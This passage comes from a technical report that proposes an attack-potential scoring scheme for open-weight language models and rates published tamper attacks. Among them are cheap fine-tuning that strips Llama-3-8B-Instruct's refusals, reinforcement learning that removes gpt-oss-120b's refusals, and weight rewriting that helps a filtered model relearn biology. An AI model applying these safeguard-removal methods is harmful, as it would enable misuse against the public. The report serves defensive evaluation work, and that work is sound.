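Zhang bases his tiers partly on a study of weapons programmes that separates novices, sub-experts and experts. A sub-expert has advanced theoretical knowledge but no practical experience of the work. That difference matters for data, because some practical knowledge never gets written down. A scale for modifiers could have five levels:

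| Subject knowledge | What the person can do |
|---|---|
| None | Can't tell a right answer from a confident wrong one |
| Graduate | Can check an answer against a textbook |
| Specialist | Can write examples and correct errors from theory |
| Practitioner | Knows from experience which written instructions fail |
| Leading specialist | Has knowledge that perhaps a few hundred people share |

The wording of the top level comes from Anthropic's threshold for new weapons. Qualifications and years of practice are reasonable evidence for the other levels, though a rater could also give each person a short test.

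### Time

The general table has ten levels for time, and reducing them to four or five can give attacks of similar length very different scores. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) uses a five-level version for cars, in which an attack that takes up to a month gets 4 points and one that takes between one and six months gets 17. A five-week attack therefore scores 13 points more than a four-week one, compared with 3 points more on the general table.

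For modified models, the levels for time could be up to a day, up to a week, up to a month, up to three months, and longer than three months. A day covers what somebody can do on impulse, and a week is about the limit for the criminal group that Zhang describes. A month is probably the longest someone could work on an attack alongside a job without much planning. Three months is what the developer Magic gives its undergraduate attacker, and is about as much labour as ENISA expects a laboratory to spend on testing a new chip at the highest level. Testers would have to estimate anything longer.

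A long time limit also matters less for models than for chips. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. An attacker willing to work for a year might do just as well by waiting for a better model.

Raters should use the intermediate values that Common Criteria permits, so that an attack just over a boundary doesn't jump a whole level. They should also date each rating, because the result can depend on what experts know at the time. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* rates time and expertise against what experts know on the day of the rating. In its examples, a change in that knowledge moves the two factors by up to 16 points, and two of the rating bands are only 5 and 6 points wide.

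### Factors that count the same thing twice

Compute and time overlap because an attacker can rent more GPUs and finish sooner. The simplest solution is to count machine hours only under compute and people's hours only under time. ENISA's method for security boxes already measures time in labour, but it also adds a third of any unattended machine time, which a rater of models would leave out. If several people share the work, the rater adds up their hours, so hiring ten writers doesn't reduce the 333 hours of writing. The rater should add waiting time only if more GPUs wouldn't shorten it.

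Search effort overlaps with compute and time, because failed runs use GPU-hours and somebody has to read the results and decide what to try next. If the compute and time figures already include this, search effort needs no separate points. The number of runs is still worth publishing, since it shows whether the attack succeeded on the first try or only after hundreds of attempts.

Data and subject knowledge are partly substitutes. An attacker who buys a good dataset doesn't need to know the chemistry, and a chemist can write one instead of buying it. An attack that uses a chemist's examples shouldn't get points for both the chemist and the examples. The rater can score the attack on each scale and count only the higher result, much as Common Criteria does with different kinds of product knowledge. A dataset that took experts years to write moves to the lowest level of the data scale if it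 later becomes free to download.

That rule scores some attacks too low. If an attacker needs both restricted data and a practitioner to interpret it, the second requirement adds nothing to the score. Adding the two scores would be fairer in that situation, but in the more common case it would count the same knowledge twice.

Machine-learning skill and subject knowledge should be separate factors. The general table adds only 2 points if an attack needs experts from different fields. That may be too few, because an engineer who can repair a training program usually can't tell whether a chemical procedure is correct.

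A separate row for money would count the same resources twice, because money can buy some of what nearly every other row measures. For example, $50,000 pays for about 18,000 H100-hours at $2.74 each, or 500 hours of a specialist's time at an assumed $100 an hour. The rater can instead publish the attack's total cost next to the score, which makes it easier to compare the attack with an attacker's budget or with Zhang's money tiers.

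### An illustrative table

The table below is an invented example that no standards body has adopted and no laboratory has tested. It has one column of points instead of ENISA's two because, once somebody has uploaded the modified model, others can repeat the attack just by downloading it.

| Factor | Level | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, including necessary failed runs | Up to 10 H100-hours | 0 |
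| | Up to 720 | 1 |
| | Up to 5,760 | 4 |
| | Up to 57,600 | 7 |
| | More than 57,600 | 11 |
| Machine-learning skill | None | 0 |
| | Recipe user | 3 |
| | Adapter | 6 |
| | Inventor | 8 |
| Data or subject knowledge, whichever scores higher | Ready-made public data; no subject knowledge | 0 |
| | Scattered public material; a graduate | 3 |
| | Examples from a specialist; a specialist | 6 |
| | Data for vetted users or from a practitioner; a practitioner | 8 |
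| | Unpublished data; a leading specialist | 11 |
| People's working time | Up to one day | 0 |
| | Up to one week | 1 |
| | Up to one month | 4 |
| | Up to three months | 10 |
| | More than three months | 13 |
| Undisclosed training details | None needed | 0 |
| | Shared under a non-disclosure agreement | 3 |
| | Known to specified teams | 7 |
| | Known to a few individuals | 11 |

Writing $C$, $M$, $D$, $K$, $T$ and $U$ for the points for compute, machine-learning skill, data, subject knowledge, time and undisclosed details, the score is

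$$s = C + M + \max(D, K) + T + U.$$

Most of the points come from the general table. The time values are the same, except that everything over three months gets the 13 points that the general table gives to four months. A recipe user gets 3 points, the same as a proficient attacker, and an adapter gets 6, the same as an expert. The compute values loosely follow ENISA's price limits. The month on one eight-GPU server falls within ENISA's price range for specialised equipment, and the month on ten servers costs about as much as the limit for that range.

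Without undisclosed details, the highest possible score is 43, compared with 36 for a released model on the general table. The old bands are therefore a reasonable starting point, though only trial ratings could confirm them. An attack that takes two weeks of work could now score up to 34, but only if it needs a new method, more than 57,600 H100-hours and unpublished data. The $9m attack would score 23 if it needed a new method but only ready-made data, which would put it in the High band instead of Moderate.

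Fast attacks that use few resources get low scores. An attack that uses ready-made data, at most 720 H100-hours and at most a month of work can't score above 13, even if the attacker has to invent the method. A model that such an attack defeats can't be rated as resistant to anything stronger than a Basic attacker.

Several of the weights are easy to dispute. The 11 points for data are based on the idea that missing knowledge is hard to replace, and there is little evidence for that. If testers find that attackers can usually generate good examples with other models, the top values for data should be lowered. One could also argue that time deserves fewer points, because a hobbyist who can't be caught loses nothing by working slowly.

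The points for undisclosed details are probably the most doubtful, since a developer earns them by publishing less. Casper and colleagues want developers to be more open about methods and evaluations as well as weights. Secrecy also stops protecting the model once one person leaks the details. A stricter rater could assume that every detail will come out and set that whole row to 0.

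## Searching for the cheapest successful modification

The successful attack with the fewest points sets the rating, so testers who miss it overrate the model's resistance, however carefully they assign points. Laboratories that test smartcards can work from catalogues of known attacks and years of trial ratings. Testers of released models have much less prior work to draw on, and several studies show that a weak search can badly mislead them.

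### A search across 21 models

Hossain and colleagues used their TamperBench toolkit to run nine attacks on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, none with more than about 8 billion parameters. Six attacks fine-tune the model on harmful data. Two fine-tune it on harmless data, to imitate a business that accidentally weakens the safeguards. The last attack alters the model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights.

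An automatic grader, StrongREJECT, scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For each pairing of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues report the highest average harm score that any of the 40 combinations of settings reached within the 10% limit on losses in the general knowledge test.

All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special defence reached 0.86 to 0.90, but some of them were already far from safe. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before modification, so its 0.90 afterwards reflects weak safeguards at release as well as a strong attack. A rater should therefore report the starting score too.

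The strongest attack, a form of fine-tuning that borrows from jailbreak prompts, produced the highest score for 14 of the 21 models. A tester who ran only that attack would have understated the worst case for the other seven. The six attacks that used harmful data had average scores between 0.76 and 0.84.

The limit on lost ability strongly affected the results. When Hossain and colleagues allowed a 20% loss instead of 10%, harm scores rose further. Without any limit, the search selected some copies that scored very high for harm but could do little else. One copy of Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test. That test has only 560 questions, but it seems to be a reasonable stand-in for general ability. In 79% to 89% of cases, depending on the test, a model that lost 10% or more on it lost at least as much on tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions.

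TamperBench searches for the most harmful copy, while a rater needs the least effort that produces a harmful enough copy. These may come from different runs. A copy that scores 0.70 might take a tenth of the computing of one that scores 0.85, and if the claim's threshold is 0.60, the rating should be based on the copy that scores 0.70. A rater could find both the most harmful copy and the least effort from the same runs by recording the effort each run took.

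### Larger and specially defended models

Hossain and colleagues also ran a smaller search on two larger models, trying 30 combinations of settings per attack. The larger models were about as easy to modify as the small ones.

| Attack | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning | Qwen3-8B: 0.81 | Qwen3-32B: 0.86 |
| Harmful fine-tuning | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: 0.83 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct: 0.93 |
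| Fine-tuning that borrows from jailbreaks | Qwen3-8B: 0.89 | Qwen3-32B: 0.88 |

The harmful fine-tuning used only 64 examples. If each run went through them ten times, at 500 tokens an example, all 30 runs on the 70-billion-parameter model would take about four H100-hours by the formula in the previous section. Model size therefore adds little to the compute needed to remove refusals, although the attacker needs a machine with enough memory. The evidence is weak because it covers only two larger models and one or two attacks, and Hossain and colleagues call these experiments preliminary.

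Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist modification. With a defence called CRL, the worst-case score was 0.87, against 0.88 without it. TAR, which trains the model against simulated attacks, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12. But the TAR model scored about 18% on the knowledge test before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

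The team then applied seven published defences to each of three models and attacked the defended models. Four defences left the average harm score within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others reduced the Llama models' knowledge scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, but the attacked copies still averaged at least 0.70 for harm. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

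All of these experiments test whether a model keeps refusing, so they don't bear on inability claims.

### Why developers' tests and outside tests disagree

Casper and colleagues report a gap between claimed and independently tested resistance, but they measure the two in different units. They count the claims in training examples (thousands or tens of thousands) and the independent results in steps (several hundred). Hossain and colleagues cite the comparison but use steps for both.

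The difference matters because one step can process many examples. At 32 or 64 examples per step, 300 steps cover 9,600 or 19,200 examples, so the two figures could describe the same amount of training. The "several hundred" figure also comes from a reading of thirteen earlier studies, not a single measurement. It is good evidence that defences tend to be weaker than advertised, but it doesn't give a reliable ratio.

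*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) reports that TAR's developers tested the defence with 28 attacks and claimed it resisted as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps. Qi and colleagues attacked it for 1,000 steps and found that it could fail. The abstract of the published conference paper on TAR, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2025), claims resistance to "hundreds of steps".

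Even 1,000 steps may overstate the effort. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models trained on filtered data, compares the lengths of the longest attacks in earlier work and warns that they reflect how long the researchers trained, not how much training the attacks needed. Some teams deliberately trained for much longer than necessary. For a rating, the length of a successful run is therefore an upper limit on the effort required, until someone tests shorter runs.

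Chance explains part of the disagreement. RepNoise's developers reported that their defence, which scrambles a model's internal representation of harmful material, kept the model refusing over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their test program presented the examples in the same order every time, so repeating the attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues used the same model, settings and program but shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times. Shuffling alone could make the defence fail, and different random orders could also defeat TAR.

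Qi and colleagues could also get a different verdict by using another implementation of the same training method, slightly altering the settings, or changing the template that wraps each test question. They used only the kinds of attack that the developers had said their defences would resist.

Weak attacks also account for some of the gap, because a developer who tests only with them can honestly report a large success. Hossain and colleagues ran a weak version of the fine-tuning attack, limited to 64 steps and 2% harmful data. They also searched for the best settings for two of the defences, which answers the objection that outsiders might configure a defence badly. Against the weak attack, the tuned version of one of these defences, Booster, lowered the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength fine-tuning, every version of both defences ended at 0.82 or higher.

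Many developers test only against fine-tuning, but a defence that withstands fine-tuning can still fail against another kind of modification. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* therefore treats resistance to fine-tuning alone as an incomplete notion of tamper resistance.

### Planning the tests

A rater can avoid most of these faults by writing a test plan before the first run. The plan starts from the claim, which already defines success, and lists the kinds of modification to try. Casper and colleagues mention several, including fine-tuning, direct edits to the weights, changes to the activations, merging with another model and compression. They add that, apart from fine-tuning, researchers haven't yet studied most methods as deliberate attacks on models with tamper-resistant training.

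The rater then estimates a score for each item on paper, as Common Criteria evaluators do, and starts with the lowest. The lowest-scoring attack is to download a copy that somebody else has modified. *Fool's Gold* reports that copies without refusals appear within days of nearly every popular release, so the rater should search for one first if the model is already public.

Each attack needs a control, a model on which it should work. If an attack fails on both the defended model and an ordinary one, the tester has probably made a mistake in the attack. *Fool's Gold* derived every attack afresh from each defended model and checked that it removed the refusals before measuring how well the defence had worked. It also set the pass criteria in advance, and seven of the eight models met them. It reported the eighth as a failure, which gives readers some reason to trust the other seven results.

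The natural control is the same model without its defence, which the public often can't get. The developer could give the laboratory a copy, much as smartcard makers supply open samples. If the control is a different model, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the defence. *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) compares three defended versions of Llama 3 8B with an undefended Llama 3.1 8B. The best defended version scores 0.321 on the paper's measure of resistance, and the undefended model scores 0.316. A difference that small could come from the change of model, or from chance, since each test has only 100 questions.

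For each attack, the plan should specify how many settings to try and how many times to repeat them with different random seeds (the starting values that determine, for example, the order of the training examples). TamperBench's 40 settings are a reasonable starting point. Five repeats of the few most promising settings would show some of the variation that Qi and colleagues found.

For every run, including failures, the laboratory should record the kind of modification, the source of the data, the H100-hours, the hours of human work, the random seed, the harm score and the model's remaining general ability. Without the failures, nobody can calculate how many attempts an attacker would need. Recording every run also prevents a laboratory from leaving out inconvenient ones. The exact settings should probably stay with the laboratory and its supervisor, as the detailed descriptions of smartcard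 attacks do.

### How large the budget has to be

The limit in the claim determines how much the testers have to try. In the report's illustrative table, points for compute trade off against points for skill and data, so an attacker who scores low on one factor may score high on another and still stay within the limit. The table below shows the most compute an attacker can use without going over the limit, assuming between a day and a week of human work and no secret training details.

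| Attacker | Limit of 9 points | Limit of 13 points | Limit of 19 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe user with ready-made data | 5,760 H100-hours | 57,600 | Any amount |
| Adapter with ready-made data | 720 | 5,760 | Any amount |
| Inventor with ready-made data | 10 | 5,760 | 57,600 |
| Recipe user with a specialist's data | Over the limit | 720 | 57,600 |
| Adapter with a specialist's data | Over the limit | 10 | 5,760 |

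A claim with a limit of 13 points covers an attacker who runs a published recipe on 57,600 H100-hours of rented compute. Testing that claim in full might cost a laboratory as much in compute as an entire Common Criteria evaluation. A claim with a limit of 19 points covers any amount of compute, which nobody can test.

A rater can extrapolate from smaller tests and explain the reasoning, as Common Criteria evaluators already do for attacks that take too long to carry out. Alternatively, the developer can add a compute limit to the claim. If most developers would need such a limit, the table gives too few points for very large amounts of compute.

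In the row for inventors, even a limit of 9 points includes a new method that a researcher could devise in a week and run on one GPU overnight. No list of known attacks would include that method, so the laboratory needs people who can invent attacks, and a stronger team will find more attacks.

### Raising the budget in stages

Testers should use the budget in stages, starting small and increasing the amount by a fixed factor each time. If an early stage succeeds, they can skip the larger ones. If no stage succeeds, they can plot the results as a curve of success against effort.

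Suppose run $r$ costs $b(r)$ H100-hours, counting the failed runs an attacker would need first. Let $h(r)$ be the harm score of the resulting copy, $g(r)$ its general ability, and $g_0$ the released model's ability. If the claim allows a loss of 10%, the effort curve is

$$H(b) = \max\{\,h(r) : b(r) \le b \text{ and } g(r) \ge 0.9\,g_0\,\}.$$

The result for compute is the smallest $b$ at which $H(b)$ reaches the threshold for success. Other kinds of effort need their own curves. For example, a tester could plot success against the amount of specialist data or the hours an expert spends on the attack.

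The curve can't go down, because an attacker who overshoots can go back to an earlier copy of the model, but harm can fall within a single run. In one run in *A Few Steps Further*, Qwen3-8B with a defence called VAA reached a harm score of 0.363 and then dropped to 0.241, while its general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255. Testing only the final model would have missed the higher score.

The same experiments show how much a larger budget can change the conclusion. The researchers put six defences on four models and attacked each of the 24 defended models at three learning rates, which control how much each step changes the weights. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful after 3,375 steps than at release. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with harmfulness between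 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

Some of these runs would not count as successes for a rating. With the CTRAP defence, which tries to make harmful training ruin the model, Zephyr-7B's harm score rose from 0.028 to 0.521 at the highest learning rate, but its general ability fell from 0.574 to 0.501, a loss of almost 13%. If the rating allowed a loss of at most 10%, the final copy would fail, although an earlier copy from the same run might pass.

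*A Few Steps Further* applies a check that Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, and colleagues recommended in 2019 for attacks on machine-learning systems. The tester plots success against the length of the attack and confirms that doubling the length doesn't raise success. Carlini's group also observed that an attacker who can run 100 steps can nearly always run 1,000.

But one doubling may not be enough, because some defences might place the model on a plateau where harmful training makes almost no progress until it reaches the edge. An invented example shows what a tester would see with a success threshold of 0.50.

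| H100-hours per attack | Best harm score, defended model | Best harm score, undefended control |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| 40 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 80 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| 160 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

The defended model passes the doubling check at 20 hours and again at 40, but the attack succeeds at 160. A laboratory that stopped at 40 hours would have reported that the defence holds. The control shows that the attack itself worked from the start.

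Longer runs are cheap on small models. Each run in *A Few Steps Further* used eight examples per step, half the number in the earlier cost example, so it would take about 36 minutes on an H100 and cost about $1.65. A run ten times as long would cost about $16.50.

Testers can't determine the minimum effort from the early part of a long run. Training programs usually start with tiny changes to the weights and increase them gradually, and in *A Few Steps Further* this warm-up lasted 337 steps. An attacker planning a short run would use a shorter warm-up and might succeed sooner. Testers therefore have to run short attacks separately, each with settings suited to its length.

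Dahlgren and Muhamed reduce the whole curve to one number. They measure the model every 100 steps for 500 steps, multiply its safety by its general ability at each point, and take the area under the resulting curve:

$$\int_0^{500} \text{safety}(t) \times \text{ability}(t)\, dt.$$

Safety here is the share of questions about dangerous biology that the model gets wrong. They argue that a model whose safety collapses after 400 steps is much more resistant than one whose safety collapses at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. A test that compares only the start and the end would rate the two as equal.

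The area under the curve is useful for ranking defences, but a rater needs the point where the curve first crosses the threshold. A model that weakens slowly and one that resists at first and then collapses can have the same area. Multiplying safety by ability exposes defences that work by damaging the model. The version of Llama 3 with TAR came last of the eleven models, with an average safety of 0.917 and an average ability of only 0.144. Random guessing among four answers would give a safety of 0.75, so a higher figure probably means the model often failed to give a valid answer.

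### When to stop

Once an attack succeeds with a score of $s$, only attacks that might score less than $s$ can change the rating, so models that are easy to modify are quick to rate. Suppose a recipe user removes the refusals in an afternoon with ready-made data and less than 10 H100-hours, which scores 3 points in the illustrative table. The tester can then skip everything that needs a specialist or a large machine, and only has to look for an existing modified copy or a finished tool that needs no skill.

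If nothing succeeds, the tester has to continue up to the limit in the claim. A sensible rule is to stop when the following conditions hold:

- Every planned attack with an estimated score within the limit has had its full budget, or the laboratory has explained why it extrapolated instead.
- Each attack worked on the control.
- The last two increases in budget didn't raise the best harm score by more than repeated runs of the same attack differ from one another.

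The plan should fix these stopping conditions in advance. Otherwise, the laboratory could stop after a run of failed attacks that happens to suit the developer who pays for the tests. It also shouldn't stop at the first promising result if an attack that would require a lower attack potential is still untested.

These rules can't guarantee that the list is complete. Casper and colleagues note that researchers don't yet know which attack settings are necessary to test a model properly and which are redundant, and trying everything would take too many resources. As a safeguard, evaluators can reserve part of the budget for a second team that hasn't seen the first team's plan. If the second team finds a successful attack with a lower rating, the first search was too narrow.

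### What an unsuccessful test shows

Failed runs put a limit on how often an attack succeeds. Suppose that each run succeeds with probability $p$ and that the runs are independent. The chance that $n$ runs all fail is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that the failures leave plausible:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Failed runs, no successes | Highest plausible success rate | Runs an attacker would need on average at that rate | Cost at $1.65 a run |
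|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1.1 | $2 |
| 5 | 45% | 2.2 | $4 |
| 40 | 7.2% | 14 | $23 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 | $166 |

After 40 failed runs, an attack that succeeds 7% of the time is still plausible, and on a small model it would cost an attacker about $23. The formula doesn't exactly fit real searches, because their runs are neither identical nor independent, but it shows why a few dozen cheap failed runs can't support a high rating.

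The conclusion also depends on what the attacker can do with the modified model. The defence in *Fool's Gold* plants errors in the model's answers. An attacker who sampled 64 answers from the defended Qwen3-14B and combined the most common details got a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of requests. With a way to check whether each detail was correct, the attacker got one for 41.7% of requests, so a test with only the weaker attacker would have missed most of the successes.

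The most resistant case in *A Few Steps Further* is Zephyr-7B with VAA, whose harm score never rose above 0.069. The researchers ran each of the three learning rates once, with one dataset, for 3,375 steps, and they say they can't tell whether the defence would survive a longer attack. The defence also greatly reduced the model's general ability, which was 0.425 at release, against 0.664 for the ordinary Zephyr.

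Qi and colleagues suggest that developers limit their claims the way makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with a specified set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover longer attacks or unusual tools, and a buyer can take that into account. Huang and colleagues come fairly close to this for their own defence. They specify the attacker's hardware and number of examples, and say they don't claim protection against more general ways of retraining the model.

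An equivalent statement for VAA would be that Zephyr-7B's harm score stayed below 0.07 during 3,375 steps of fine-tuning on 9,000 public examples, at three learning rates with one run each. A rater could convert the resources used into points, but the total would be for the largest attack that failed. It would become a rating only after the testers had also tried the other attacks worth the same number of points or fewer.

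## Three releases rated step by step

Published studies describe attacks on three open-weight releases in enough detail to try out the scoring. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct relies mainly on refusal training. The *Deep Ignorance* models come from a project that filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before release by trying to make it dangerous.

Each attack below gets points on the general Common Criteria table and on the illustrative table for modifiers. Both tables use the same bands, from Basic (up to 9) to Beyond High (25 or more). "Guess" marks every level based on judgement instead of a published figure.

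### Removing the refusals from Llama-3-8B-Instruct

For safeguard removal, the claim would be that the model keeps refusing harmful requests after modification. In the TamperBench tests, fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples gave the model a harm score of 0.83. Running all 40 settings would take about 35 minutes on an H100 and cost about $1.60, assuming as many tokens per run as in the estimate for the 70-billion-parameter model.

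| Factor | General table | Illustrative table | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to one day: 0 | Up to one day: 0 | Guess. The search for settings was automatic, but nobody timed the person who set it up. |
| Skill | Proficient: 3 | Recipe user: 3 | The attack program is public. Somebody has to run it and check the result. |
| Inside knowledge | Public: 0 | None needed: 0 | Anyone can download the weights. |
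| Access | Unlimited: 0 | No such factor | The attacker has a copy. |
| Equipment or compute | Standard: 0 | Up to 10 H100-hours: 0 | The calculation above. That a rented GPU counts as standard is a guess. |
| Data | No such factor | Ready-made: 0 | 64 examples |
| Total | 3, Basic | 3, Basic | |

The guess about time hardly matters. If the person needed a month, the total would be 7 on both tables, which is still Basic.

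Refusals can be removed from larger models too. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI removed them from gpt-oss-120b. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, and rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%. With a little tuning, the model kept its ability on tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The attack therefore works on a much larger model, but the paper doesn't report how much compute or time this step took.

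A total of 3 is also an upper limit, because a layman who downloads an already modified copy scores 0 on both tables. A rater would have to check that a copy of this exact model exists and that it passes the test for success.

### Relearning biology in the *Deep Ignorance* models

*Deep Ignorance* is unusually useful to a rater because the team published both a filtered model and a matching unfiltered one. Each has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The stronger filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage.

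The team measured biological knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It also used versions of the set that are harder to pass by guessing.

| Test before any attack | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio without the questions that other models could guess | 43.0% | 35.4% | 25% |
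| WMDP-Bio with each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | – |

The filter lowered the biology scores by 8 to 12 points and barely lowered the others. But even the unfiltered model is weak compared with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size that scored 64.6% on the questions in the first row. A real attacker would start from Llama, so the experiment is more a test of the protection method than of a model anyone would misuse.

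In the main attack, the team fine-tuned the models on 24,453 biology papers, including the papers behind the test questions. Two passes through the collection totaled 305 million tokens and took about 10,000 steps. The team ran the attack four times, twice training all the weights and twice training only a small set of added weights. It reports that the filtered models resisted throughout.

The four runs took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, according to Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They estimate that one full run takes close to 10 H200-hours and costs $50. *Deep Ignorance* doesn't make clear whether the 17 hours cover one run or all four, but the estimate fits the usual formula:

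$$6 \times 6.9 \times 10^{9} \times 305 \times 10^{6} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations},$$

or about 12 H100-hours. Up to 60 runs of this size would still fall within the same level of the illustrative table, so the number of failed attempts probably doesn't matter.

| Factor | General table | Illustrative table | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to one week: 1 | Up to one week: 1 | Guess. The study gives machine time only. |
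| Skill | Proficient: 3 | Recipe user: 3 | Guess. The attack is ordinary fine-tuning. |
| Inside knowledge | Public: 0 | None needed: 0 | The team published the models and the filtering code. |
| Access | Unlimited: 0 | No such factor | The attacker has a copy. |
| Equipment or compute | Standard: 0 | Up to 720 H100-hours: 1 | Two H200s. "Standard" is a guess, and "specialised" would add 4 points. |
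| Data | No such factor | Shared with vetted users: 8 | Researchers have to apply for the collection. |
| Total | 4, Basic | 13, Enhanced-Basic | |

The data row accounts for nearly all of the difference. The papers come from PubMed, a public index of medical research, so a graduate might assemble a similar collection. That would reduce the data row from 8 points to 3 and the total to 8, but nobody seems to have tested such a collection. If somebody reposted the original collection, the total would fall to 5.

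The data for a real attack could be harder to get. *Deep Ignorance* reports that the WMDP datasets and tests together cost over $200,000 to make, and estimates that good fine-tuning data would cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars. It adds that nobody knows how much effort it would take to make a dangerous dataset or how well the dataset would work.

### Did any attack on the filter succeed?

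These totals count as ratings only if the attack succeeded, and the studies disagree about whether it did. Maiwald and colleagues write that the 10,000 steps recover the lost performance, and conclude that undoing the filter costs under $100. But *Deep Ignorance* reports that the model resists the attack for up to 10,000 steps, not that it recovers the lost performance at that point. It shows the scores after the attack only as curves in a plot and sets no threshold for success.

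A newer study attacked the same published models. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that the resistance depends on how the weights happen to represent the model. Two sets of weights can give identical answers and still learn at different speeds. Their simplest example is a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, that answers $abx$ to an input $x$ of 1 or −1, where the right answer is $x$. With $a=0$ and $b=1$, the model always answers 0, and one training step of size 1 fixes it completely:

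$$a \leftarrow a - (ab-1)\,b = 0 + 1 = 1.$$

With $a=0$ and $b=0$, it also always answers 0, but the same calculation changes nothing, and the model never learns.

Rosati and colleagues rewrote the weights of the filtered model without changing its answers, then fine-tuned it for 293 steps on WMDP-Bio. The rewriting takes a single pass over some of the weights and needs no data.

| Accuracy after 293 steps | Training questions | Held-out questions |
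|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered model, weights rewritten first | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered model | 68.9% | 60.0% |

The researchers also made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one by rewriting its weights. They limit their conclusion to these runs and this budget, and with three runs per model the averages are uncertain by several points. Still, the experiment undermines the idea that missing knowledge alone explains why the filtered model learned slowly.

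Whether the attack counts as a success depends on the threshold. Before any attack, the unfiltered model scored 52.8% on all of WMDP-Bio. The rewritten model scored 54.0% on the held-out questions, which just passes that mark if those questions are about as hard as the full set. But WMDP-Bio is a poor test. *Deep Ignorance* found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and that three other models could all answer 405 of the questions from the options alone. Fine-tuning on some of the questions may teach the model these shortcuts along with biology.

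The attack scores 7 on both tables. Rewriting the weights takes an expert or an adapter (6 points), and a week of work adds 1, though both levels are guesses. The questions are public, and at the batch size in *Deep Ignorance*, 293 steps take under half an hour on an H100. If the researchers release their code as planned, a proficient person could repeat the attack, and the score would drop to 4.

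| Attack on the filtered model | Did it succeed? | General table | Illustrative table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the unmodified model a paper with the answer | Yes, if the claim allows documents | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tune on 305 million tokens | Disputed | 4 | 13 |
| Rewrite the weights, then fine-tune briefly | Probably, on a weak test | 7 | 7 |

The document attack shows little about harm, because the team wrote those questions so that a non-expert could answer them from the paper's abstract. Circuit Breaking, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, stopped the filtered model from using such documents. But no version withstood fine-tuning and a document together.

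### Other tests of filtering

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the *Deep Ignorance* training at the same scale. Researchers have tested filtering on other kinds of model, and one of those results supports a firmer score.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from the UK's AI Security Institute, trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences instead of text. They left out viral proteins, then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences until they matched otherwise identical models trained without filtering. That match is a clear definition of success, and the attack achieved it at every size. The attack took less than half an H100-hour at 150 million parameters and 12–20 H100-hours, or $47–79, at 3 billion.

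That attack scores 4 on the general table, assuming a proficient person working for a week. It scores 5 on the illustrative table because the compute adds a point. The week is a guess, since I have no published figure for the working time. I am also guessing that sequences from a public database count as ready-made data. A similar result on a large language model would put filtering firmly in the Basic band wherever the missing data is easy to get.

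Studies disagree about how model size affects filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering suppresses knowledge more effectively as pretraining compute grows. Maiwald and colleagues saw the same trend, and also found that larger models need a larger fraction of their training tokens to recover. They note that this contradicts earlier work on GPT-2, an older language model.

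Developers can also filter the training data and, at intervals during training, push the weights away from the unwanted subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did this for medicine in *DETER*. With a 1-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as with filtering alone to make it predict medical papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

That is a large improvement, but it might not change a rating. If the same factor applied to the 305-million-token attack, the compute would rise from 12 to about 240 H100-hours and cost about $650. The illustrative table gives both amounts 1 point. A developer could reasonably object that the levels are too wide to reflect such progress.

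### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

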